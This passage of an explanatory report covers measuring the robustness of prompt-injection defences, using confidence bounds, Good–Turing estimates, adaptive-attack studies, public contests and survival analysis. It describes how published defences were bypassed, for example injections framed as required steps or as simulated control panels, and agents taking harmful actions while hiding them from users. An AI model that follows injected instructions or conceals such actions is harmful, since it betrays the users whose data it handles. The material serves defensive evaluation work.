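This plan doesn't need a correction for running 40 tests, because the company accepts the fix only if all 40 strategies pass. A correction is normally needed because each test adds another chance of error. Here, if any strategy has a true rate of 1% or more, the fix can pass only if that strategy does, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other 39 tests can only make a false pass less likely. The company would need a correction if it published a list of whichever strategies passed and claimed 95% confidence in the whole list.

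The cost is a very high risk of a false fail. If every strategy has a true success rate of 0.1%, the fix has a 74% chance of passing each test, but the chance of passing all 40 is

0.999¹¹⁹⁶⁰ = 0.0000064,

or about 1 in 160,000. On average, there would be 12 successful attacks. Even a fix with a rate of 0.01% throughout would fail 70% of the time.

Running more trials without allowing any successes makes matters worse. The company has to do both, as it did for a single strategy. In each of these plans, the false-pass risk is still at most 5%:

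| Successes allowed per strategy | Trials per strategy | Total trials | Chance that a fix with a 0.1% rate throughout passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 11,960 | 0.0006% |
| 1 | 473 | 18,920 | 3% |
| 2 | 628 | 25,120 | 35% |
| 3 | 773 | 30,920 | 72% |
| 4 | 913 | 36,520 | 91% |

With three times as many trials, a good fix will usually pass a test that it would otherwise almost always fail. An automated set-up makes 36,520 trials practical, although writing 913 suitably varied attacks for each strategy may not be easy.

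A company that can't run that many trials could make a weaker claim. Showing that each strategy succeeds less than 5% of the time takes 59 clean trials per strategy, or 2,360 in total. The smallest option spreads about 300 trials over all 40 strategies, which gives each only seven or eight. Seven clean trials are compatible with a success rate of 35%, so the test could show that the average is below 1% and still miss a strategy that works a third of the time.

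The number 40 is a judgement. He et al. considered dictionaries of 16, 32 and 64 strategies before choosing 32. At 299 trials per strategy, these would take 4,784, 9,568 and 19,136 trials. A shorter list needs fewer trials, but it may group a strategy that works with several that don't. The company should therefore settle and publish its list before the test, so that nobody can merge a successful strategy into a broader category afterwards.

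### Estimating how many strategies are missing

The list may also leave out strategies that attackers already use. Testers can estimate how often attacks use these missing strategies from the number of strategies that appear only once in their collection, a method called Good–Turing estimation.

Suppose the company gathers 200 attacks from outside researchers and sorts them into 14 strategies. Five strategies appear many times, three appear twice and six appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack uses a new strategy is the number of strategies seen once divided by the number of attacks:

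6/200 = 3%.

To see why this works, let *pᵢ* be the chance that an attack uses strategy *i*. The last of *n* attacks uses a new strategy if none of the previous *n* − 1 used it, which has probability

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The expected number of strategies seen exactly once is *n* times this sum, because that one appearance could be at any of the *n* positions. So dividing the observed number by *n* estimates the chance of a new strategy, without assuming anything about how many strategies exist or how common they are.

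A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many strategies have not been seen. The estimate is the square of the number seen once, divided by double the number seen twice, or 6²/(2 × 3) = 6. Adding these to the 14 already seen, the company should suspect that at least 20 strategies are in circulation.

The company can combine the 3% with the results of a stratified test. Suppose it has shown that attacks using the 14 known strategies succeed less than 1% of the time. In the worst case, where every unseen strategy always works, the next attack from the same researchers could succeed about 4% of the time. Most of that risk would come from strategies the company had never tested.

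### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Software engineers use the same estimate in fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to find any that make it fail. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to ecologists catching insects in a rainforest and estimating how many species they have missed. In fuzzing, a species can be a path that an input takes through the program's code. If no input has caused a crash, any input that would cause one must belong to an unseen species. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it crashes the program. Böhme calls this chance of a crash the residual risk.

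In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image library for a week without finding a crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had reached 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had reached only 95 paths exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. Estimates of the total number of paths were less steady, since the 12-hour figures imply about 6,370 paths, but the estimate after a week was 5,408, of which AFL had found all but 16.

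Böhme's argument requires that the same input always has the same effect, but a prompt injection can fail ten times and then succeed. So the email company needs the zero-failure tests for known strategies as well as an estimate for the unseen ones.

An injection may also combine several strategies. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) addresses a similar problem in software, where one input can reach many new parts of a program at once. In its example, the hundredth run enters an unexplored region and raises the number of parts seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by 100 runs gives more than 10, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reach at least one such part. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. The company can likewise count the attacks that contain a strategy seen only once.

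### How adaptive search biases the estimate

Good–Turing estimation assumes that the chance of drawing each species stays the same throughout the test. Modern fuzzers break this assumption because they keep promising inputs and vary them further. In 2018, Böhme found the estimates reasonably accurate for AFL despite this. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimators systematically and substantially understate the residual risk of such a search. They call this adaptive bias. As the fuzzer builds on promising inputs, its chance of finding a particular error rises, but the estimate still reflects the earlier period when that chance was lower. An engineer who relies on the estimate might stop after a small fraction of the testing needed.

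Correcting the bias is difficult. Lee and Böhme used eight programs to test three estimators designed for adaptive search. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and typically by more than 2,000. Their own estimator was the most accurate of the three, but it was typically about 30 times too high. Erring high is better, because an overestimate wastes testing time, while an underestimate can lead a company to release an unsafe product.

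An iterative-adaptive attacker searches in much the same way, and each partial success makes related attacks more likely. A count of strategies from the first hundred attempts may therefore be a poor predictor of the next thousand. An attack tool that keeps repeating itself causes the opposite problem. If a tool produced 7,000 injections from five strategies and used each many times, no strategy would appear only once, so the estimated chance of a new one would be zero. That estimate could be fair for the tool's next injection, but it wouldn't predict what a person might try.

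Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. For example, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find a fault that only a low battery triggers, however long it runs. Similarly, if the researchers who supplied the company's 200 attacks all wrote in English, their collection contains no information about attacks in other languages.

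### Strategies nobody has invented yet

Good–Turing estimation covers strategies that are in use but missing from the sample. A strategy that nobody has invented can't appear in today's attacks, so it doesn't affect the number of strategies seen once. It might appear in half of all attacks after somebody publishes it, but the company can't tell from its collection whether or when that will happen.

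There is some evidence that completely new strategies are uncommon. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues (2026) broke down the attacks in 32 jailbreaking papers, published over two years, into basic techniques. This work is the source of He and colleagues' dictionary method. Later attacks were largely recombinations of earlier techniques, and the more techniques the dictionary covered, the better it explained attacks it had not seen. Dabas and colleagues also found that training on varied combinations of techniques made models more resistant to unfamiliar jailbreaks, and that covering more techniques mattered more than simply adding data.

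If the same holds for prompt injection, testing a wide range of known strategies offers some protection against future ones. But a fix that stops two strategies separately may not stop them together. Forty strategies form 780 pairs, and testing each pair 299 times would take 233,220 trials. Recombinations are also easier to recognise once published than to predict. And if new attacks are only "largely" recombinations, one that isn't could still defeat the fix.

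The company can test whether its fix works against unfamiliar strategies by withholding some from the developers. Suppose it chooses ten at random from its list, the developers build the fix without seeing them, and all ten fail against it. The zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 26% of the strategies on such a list would get past the fix. Lowering that figure to 1% would take 299 withheld strategies, more than nine times the number in He and colleagues' whole dictionary.

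## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the fix

An upper confidence bound applies only to the mix of attacks that the tester sampled. A real attacker can study the fix before choosing an attack, so the attacks that reach the product don't come from that mix. Sampling more attacks from the same mix tightens the bound but doesn't extend it to attacks chosen this way.

In symbols, let *q*(*a*) be the share of attack *a* in the tester's mix, and *s*(*a*) its chance of succeeding against the fix. The test estimates the average,

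Σ *q*(*a*) *s*(*a*),

but an attacker who finds the best attack succeeds with probability max *s*(*a*). That maximum can be 100% even when the average is tiny. Sequential tests that stay valid when the tester picks attacks adaptively don't close this gap, because they cover only the attacks that tester ran.

The argument depends on the attacker reacting to the fix. A criminal who sends the same text to thousands of companies doesn't adapt to any one company's fix, so a good static sample of attacks may predict fairly well how often that criminal succeeds.

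### Finding one attack in 100,000

Suppose injections against the email assistant vary in five features, such as the strategy, the apparent sender and the format, and each feature has ten possible values. Suppose also that the fix stops all but one of the 100,000 combinations. A tester who draws combinations at random has a 0.3% chance of finding that one in 299 trials, and would need about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance.

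If an attacker can tell when one feature is right, perhaps because the assistant begins to draft the forwarding email before it stops, they can work out the features one at a time. Each feature takes at most ten tries, so they will find the working combination within 50 attempts.

The speed comes entirely from the feedback. If every wrong combination fails the same way, the attacker has to search blindly, which takes about 50,000 attempts on average. Researchers who automate such searches therefore work hard to measure partial progress. Nasr and colleagues had a second language model rate each failed injection from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no would have reduced their method to random search. A company can withhold some feedback, as Irarrázaval did, but that is harder once the product is on sale to the public.

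### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Three of the defences rely on prompt wording, three on retraining, four on filters and two on a secret check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

The attacks also came in four kinds. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. Reinforcement learning attacks train a language model to write better attacks. Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising attempts so far. In the fourth kind, human red-teamers do much the same by hand. All four propose attacks, score the results, keep the best and revise them.

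This table shows the results of the search attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts at each. In each cell, the first figure is the share of scenarios that AgentDojo's static attack broke, and the second is the share that the search attack broke. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B retrained to resist injections.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Meta SecAlign | GPT-5 Mini |
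|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 5% → 96% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 4% → 99% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% → 90% | 6% → 94% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% → 94% | 4% → 95% | 0% → 75% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% → 71% | 0% → 64% | 0% → 49% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% → 90% | 4% → 82% | 0% → 56% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 84% | 0% → 71% |

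The most striking result is that the attack success rate against Spotlighting rose from 1% to 99%, but the 1% was due in large part to the underlying model, on which static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. Meta SecAlign had a published static attack success rate of 2%, and search broke 96% of scenarios. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked even with no added defence, so the zeros in that column don't show that any of the defences work.

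The remaining defences did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case tested against both StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, and Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence. RPO, a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks, failed in 98% of cases. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could replace the user's task with another and get over 80% accuracy on the new one.

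Each bypass exploited an assumption behind the defense. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data, on the assumption that an injection has to distract the model from that request. The search found injections that presented the harmful action as a step the request required. The filters are designed to catch injections that look like attacks, but many of the successful ones read like routine office notes. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the outside data, and flags an injection if the model fails to repeat the key. Its attacker found text that changed the task but still let the model repeat the key.

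Tests of MELON give the clearest measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the outside data. A search with no information about this design still reached an attack success rate of 76% on Llama 3.3 70B. With information about the design, the search produced injections that took effect only when the agent was working on the user's real task, and the success rate rose to 95%.

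### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, built from AgentDojo tasks, several models and a range of defences. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and they beat every challenge even though they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

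The automated search had also attempted 29 of the same combinations of scenario, model and defence. It succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants between them succeeded in all 29. However, this comparison counts the whole crowd as one attacker and gives the search a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Some of the crowd's advantage therefore came from its size. The result is just as relevant to a company with a public product, because the company also has to withstand the best of its attackers.

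The share of submissions that succeeded is much less informative. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions worked with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting probably didn't make the agent weaker. The contest awarded more points for shorter injections, so people who had found one that worked kept submitting trimmed versions of it, and each version counted as another success. When attackers choose what to send and how often, their success rate per attempt depends on those choices as well as on the defence.

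### Building attacks against the defended system

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker even more access. Their attacker knew the weights of both the agent's model and the defence, and used them to compute a string of text that made the injection work. They tested eight defences on 100 cases, with agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attack success rate was above 50% against every defence.

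One defence was a trained filter that flagged 61% of the original injections. Zhan and colleagues optimised each string both to control the agent and to look harmless to the filter, which then flagged 1% of injections against the Vicuna agent and 10% against the Llama agent. Another defence paraphrased outside text to scramble such strings, so they computed a string whose paraphrase would still control the agent. Adding a second model to check the first helps less than it seems to if the same text can fool both.

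The increase partly reflects a stronger attack, as well as the failure of the defences. Ordinary injections had worked only 9% of the time on the undefended Llama agent, so an attack that succeeded more than 50% of the time on a defended agent was far stronger. To find out how much a defence helps, testers need to run the strong attack with and without it, as Nasr and colleagues did (see the table above). On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, which is a real improvement but far from a fix.

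In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0. The researchers used three automated attacks to build injections that make Gemini leak a secret from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. They tested the defences first with injections built against the undefended model and then with injections built against the defended one. They scored each injection on conversations it hadn't been built for, so a success rate of 90% means that a single injection would work on nine users in ten.

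The injections built against the defence did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences made the feedback noisy, so the search got stuck even though working injections existed. A tester who ran only the adaptive attack would have overrated those defences, so it is worth also replaying attacks built for the unfixed version.

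Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the robustness of Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on prompt injections, if they had tested it only with old attacks. A set of 1,799 prompts with injections built for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. New injections built for Gemini 2.5 then succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario. The old and new attacks covered different scenarios, so these figures don't measure exactly how much the old attacks understated the risk.

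When Google ended the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information, the success rate of adaptive attacks in the calendar scenario dropped from 94.6% to 6.2%. However, the warning could stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

### Fifteen rounds instead of one

An attacker that can learn from its failures doesn't need the model's weights or even a description of the fix. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three commercial models attack one another in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept a memory of every earlier round, while the defender started each round afresh.

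None of the 315 first-round attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, a result that would pass a 299-trial test for a 1% limit. Within 15 rounds, attackers had succeeded in 25 of the 315 contests, or 7.9%. The rate rose from 0% to 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 1.0% to 16.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it was still rising when the rounds ended.

Repetition alone could explain much of this. If every round had an independent 0.55% chance of success, attackers would succeed in 7.9% of contests over 15 rounds, and there would still be about an 18% chance that all 315 first rounds failed. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same 15 attempts but no memory of them won none of 36. This is good evidence that learning matters, at least in those scenarios. It is less certain that other tests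 would show as large an overall increase, because the researchers had revised their scenarios to let attacks develop over several rounds.

OpenAI found the same pattern while developing GPT-Red, a model trained to find prompt injections. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to use either as separate attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each response. The attacker succeeded more often with the sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

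*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested browser agents built on newer models. In one experiment, each of 1,024 tasks had an existing injection that the attacker could revise for up to 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% (GPT-5.5) and 4% of tasks. After revision, the rates were 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and at least 78.81% for the other five agents. If the attacker had only repeated the original injections against GPT-5.5, with a 0.49% chance of success each time, 64 attempts would have succeeded on at most 27% of tasks.

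Attackers' success depends heavily on the harm they are trying to cause. They could corrupt Sonnet 5's answer in 40.57% of the tasks where that was the goal, but they could make it change something in an application in only 7.90% of the tasks with that goal. A company worried about a model forwarding its files should therefore measure how often attackers can make the model do that.

### The output filter that never leaked

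*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that survived a long adaptive attack. The researchers put three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions and had a second model try to extract them, with ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence.

After 25 rounds, only the undefended chatbot had leaked everything. With more rounds, the attacker extracted the secrets from five more configurations, the weakest in round 39 and the strongest in round 277. A combination of defences without an output filter leaked only fragments, in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The two configurations with an output filter, which blocks any reply that contains text from the standing instructions, never leaked. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks on these two, but the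 six runs of 5,000 that they describe would add up to 30,000.

For a fixed mix of attacks, no successes in 15,000 trials would put the success rate below 0.02%. But the scoring program could miss the same leaks as the filter, because both looked only for exact text. If the chatbot had encoded a secret, the reply would have passed the filter and the program would have recorded no leak. The search would also have dropped that line of attack, because it kept only the attacks that scored well.

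Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded replies can get past both checks. An attacker who knew about the filter would probably try them early, so the result supports the claim that the filter stops word-for-word leaks and little more. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product. The paper's other advice, to keep secrets out of the model's instructions, doesn't depend on the flawed measurement.

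### Whether the attackers had unfair advantages

Many of these attackers had more access than a stranger sending an email would have. Zhan and colleagues used the model's weights, and the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* used each filter's confidence score. Some of that access is realistic, since anyone can download filters such as PromptGuard and practise on them, but a real attacker would usually have less access to a company's private filter.

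*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker with much less information. The attacker doesn't know which defence it faces, sees only how often an injection succeeds across several users' requests, and has six rounds to revise it. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the static attack never worked, but the revised injections succeeded in 28% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded in only 4.6%. Limited access therefore makes an attacker less dangerous, but a static test can still miss attacks that would succeed after revision.

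The attacks also took few resources. In the scenarios where the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Shi and colleagues needed less than $10 to build a highly successful injection for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Several of the defences were academic prototypes, which is another objection to these results, but Model Armor is a Google product, and Gemini 2.5 was a commercial model trained against injections. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The objection is stronger for tests that switch off the safeguards around a model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe one small test with Google's safeguards on, in which the attacker broke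 6 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. That success rate of 7.5% is far below 90%, but the attacker's budget was also far smaller.

Restrictions in the surrounding software have held up better than filters. Ma and colleagues tested three systems that limit which tools an agent may use or where the details of an action may come from, and attacks succeeded in at most 11% of cases for every type of user request. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an adaptive attack on Progent, one of the three, succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. But the adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, so its low success rate is only weak evidence that Progent is strong. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan every action before reading outside data, because their attacks were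 bound to fail against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios. Their twelve results therefore don't extend to such designs.

The scores can't rank the defences, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, because they used different benchmarks and chose whichever attack looked most promising for each defence. Even within one benchmark, separate runs of the search vary a lot. A company shouldn't choose PIGuard over MELON because PIGuard's 71% is lower than MELON's 89%, especially as PIGuard cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of completed tasks from 74% to 39%. These problems don't make the original near-zero results any more credible, because the evidence against those results comes from comparing two attacks on the same defence.

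### What a failed attack is worth

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They are right if a defence counts as robust only when no attacker can ever beat it.

This is too strict as a statement about evidence. A failed attack should raise confidence in a fix to the extent that the attack would have beaten a weak fix, but it is hard to know whether it would have. The usual check is to run the same attack on a system known to be vulnerable. However, an attacker can pass this check and still be too weak to test the fix.

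Kurakin and colleagues had swarms of 16 cooperating agents search for injections in 100 scenarios. When the agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, they broke 89 of the scenarios on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash within 150 queries, so they were competent attackers. They broke none on Gemini 4 Argon, and the zero-failure formula gives an upper confidence bound of 3% on the share of such scenarios they could break. When the agents ran on Argon instead, with the same number of queries, they broke 13 of the scenarios on Argon, far more than the 3% bound, which held only for the weaker attacker.

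### Claims about a named attacker

A company can still make a useful claim if it names the attacker. It should state what the attacker knows about the fix, what access they have to the product and how much they can spend. These are results for one model, Gemini 4 Argon, against four such attackers:

| Attacking model | What the attacker sees | Queries per scenario | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
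| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Argon's actions | 150 | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Argon's actions and reasoning | 150 | 8 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Argon's actions | 150 | 13 of 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Argon's actions | 320 | 34 of 100 |

"Argon resists 100% of attacks" and "Argon resists 66% of attacks" are both accurate, but neither is much use without the rest of the row in the table. Both figures also depend on what the attacker wanted the model to do. The injected goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading, and Google had switched off the safeguards around the model. A product with safeguards might do better at refusing to forward a confidential file.

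Safe makers have long made claims of this kind. A safe rated TL-30 by UL, an American testing company, withstands 30 minutes of attack with specified hand and power tools. A TRTL-30 safe also withstands cutting torches for that long. Only time spent working on the safe counts toward the 30 minutes, and the testers may study its design beforehand. The owner accepts that the safe can be opened, and compares the rating with the time a burglar would have before the police arrived.

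The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, extends the idea to attackers with different skills. Evaluators score an attack on five factors:

| Factor | Lowest score | Example of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Sensitive design details: 7 |
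| Opportunity for access | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |

The easiest successful attack determines the product's rating. Suppose a proficient attacker, who scores 3 for expertise, spends a week finding an injection for the email assistant. The week adds 1 point. Using public information, a laptop and their own subscription adds nothing, so the total is 4. A product earns even the lowest rating only if every successful attack scores at least 10, so this assistant would get none. An attack that took an expert a month and required sensitive design details would score 17.

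Opening a second TL-30 safe takes a burglar roughly as long as opening the first, but an attacker who has spent a week finding a prompt injection can send it to every customer the same afternoon. The 94.6% result for Gemini 2.5 shows how well a single text can carry over from one user to another. The company should therefore set the attempt budget according to what an attacker could gain from all its customers together. Smart card evaluators face a similar problem, and they score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it.

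For the email assistant, a claim might read, "In tests during November 2026, professional red-team pairs who had the full design of the fix, their own accounts and 40 hours each could not make the assistant send a file outside the company." Each pair in the sample is free to adapt, as in a test of whole campaigns. If 29 pairs tried and all failed, we could again say with 95% confidence that the next pair's chance of success is below 10%.

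A claim that a fix works should include the date it was tested, because attackers improve. A safe's rating lasts for years because drills and torches change slowly, but a prompt injection result can become outdated much sooner. Argon's perfect record against attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped being a guide to its security as soon as attackers could use Argon itself.

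## Public contests and open challenges

A company that hires red-team pairs knows who is attacking its product, but its budget limits how many people it can hire and so how many ideas it gets. A public contest attracts far more people, though the organisers learn little about who they are or how hard they tried.

Companies ran such contests long before language models, offering prizes to anyone who could break their firewalls or encryption. If nobody won, they presented the product as secure. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, called this a fallacy. He objected that the contests are generally unfair, that nobody controls the analysis, and that prizes are rarely good incentives.

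### 464 people against 13 models

In March 2026, Gray Swan published the results of a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. Contestants saw the agent's conversation so far and the exact harmful action they had to cause, then wrote text for the agent to come across, such as the body of a marketing email.

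Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke every model in at least some scenarios. In the main rounds, they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. About 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions met this second condition, so the model must have taken a harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its reported success rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was about 16%. The maker of an email assistant would consider forwarding a confidential file a failure whether or not the assistant told the user.

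The contest partly answers Schneier's objection about controls. The platform gave the models random names, different for each contestant, so nobody could choose a target by its reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Opus 4.5's low rate can't be due only to weak attackers, because largely the same people broke other models far more often.

The ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. For tool-using agents, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, which is about as narrow as it would be if every attempt were independent. But the attempts weren't independent, because a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results and contestants reused what worked. Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A real attacker would usually know less about the conversation and the agent's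 tools, as they argue, but the concealment rule lowered the rates, and a more skilled crowd could have raised them. The rates also describe the models alone, since Gray Swan asked developers who normally add filters to switch them off.

### Attacks that carried over between models

Gray Swan ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

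A company that tests its fix with attacks collected from weaker products could therefore get a clean result that is almost no evidence the fix works. Attacks that have beaten the strongest available model make a much harder test. The 44 attacks are a small sample, though, and some may have come from the same few people. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which would make attacks seem to transfer between models more easily than they do. Gray Swan ran each attack only once during the contest, so unreliable attacks could count as successes, and many failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten.

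The results also show why the number of contestants matters. One person wrote all 63 of the nearly identical attacks that used the most widespread template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The template presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel, and the models wrongly treated the panel as having authority over them. Each of the next three most widespread templates also came from a single person, a different one each time.

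If the company had hired 29 of the 464 contestants at random, it would have had about a 6% chance (29/464) of including the person behind the 63 attacks. An automated search can make far more attempts than a person, but it may never try an idea like this one. This is consistent with the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where people together beat every challenge and the automated search did not.

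### LLMail-Inject

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge used a simulated product much like the email assistant. Contestants sent it emails and tried to make it send a message that its user had not asked for. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 208,095 different submissions from 839 participants.

The challenge included four kinds of defence. Spotlighting marked the emails as data. A text classifier and a language model acting as a judge each checked for injections. The fourth, TaskTracker, monitored the assistant's internal activity for signs that an email had changed its task. Some levels combined all four.

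Teams that got past the classifier needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. Teams that got past the judge needed an average of 506, with a standard deviation of 948. If every team had the same constant chance of success on each submission, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. For the classifier it was nearly five times the average, so the teams must have differed widely. Most of the successful teams probably needed far fewer than 89 submissions, while a few needed thousands.

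The scoring rules affect these counts too. Microsoft gave more points for harder levels and broke ties in favour of teams that solved their levels earlier. A team had good reason to move on once it solved a level, and it could apply what it had learned to the next one. The count for a hard level therefore leaves out some of the work that went into solving it.

Both averages also leave out every team that never succeeded, so they are a poor measure of how much effort it takes to get past a defence and can't show that the judge is six times as hard to beat as the classifier.

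### Counting the teams that gave up

Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure how long patients survive after a treatment. If a patient is still alive when the study ends, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Statisticians call such observations censored. The result for a team that stops after 200 failed attempts is also censored, because the team's first success would have come after attempt 200, if at all.

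Suppose ten teams attack the old version of the email assistant and ten attack the new one, with these results:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First successes came on attempt | 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 120, 160 | 10, 30, 150 |
| Teams that stopped without a success | 2 after 200 attempts | 4 after 50 attempts, 3 after 200 |
| Average for successful teams only | 65 | 63 |
| Total attempts per successful team | 115 | 330 |

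Seven teams failed against the new version and only two against the old one. The average for the new version is low because it leaves out the teams that failed, which would have raised it. Counting only the successful teams therefore makes it look as if the fix did nothing.

The last row includes everyone. If each attempt has the same chance of success *p*, a team that succeeds on attempt *t* contributes *p*(1 − *p*)ᵗ⁻¹ to the probability of the results, and a team that stops after *c* failures contributes (1 − *p*)ᶜ. With *w* successful teams and *T* attempts in total, these multiply to

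*pʷ*(1 − *p*)ᵀ⁻ʷ,

which is largest when *p* = *w*/*T*. The estimated average wait is therefore *T*/*w*. For the new version, that is 990/3, or 330 attempts, nearly three times the figure for the old one. With so few teams, this could still be luck. If the two versions were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 9% of the time.

A constant chance of success is a poor assumption when teams differ as much as they did in LLMail-Inject. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids it. Each time a team succeeds, the tester works out what share of the teams still trying have not succeeded, and multiplies these shares together. For the new version, nine of ten teams remain after attempt 10, and eight of nine after attempt 30. Four teams then give up, so only four are still trying at attempt 150, when one of them succeeds. The estimated share that would hold out for 200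 attempts is

9/10 × 8/9 × 3/4 = 60%.

A team that kept going for 200 attempts would have a 40% chance of success against the new version, compared with 80% against the old one. Counting successful teams would give 30% for the new version.

This estimate assumes that the four teams that left early were as likely to succeed as those that stayed. They may have left because they were making no progress, in which case 40% is too high. The figure could be as low as 30%, if none of the four would have succeeded by attempt 200, or as high as 70%, if all of them would have. A contest organiser can narrow that range by asking teams why they stopped, or by paying them to continue.

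The company should publish the full curve showing what share of teams succeed within a given number of attempts, including 10, 100 and 1,000, because a team that needs only ten attempts is a greater threat to its customers than the average team.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

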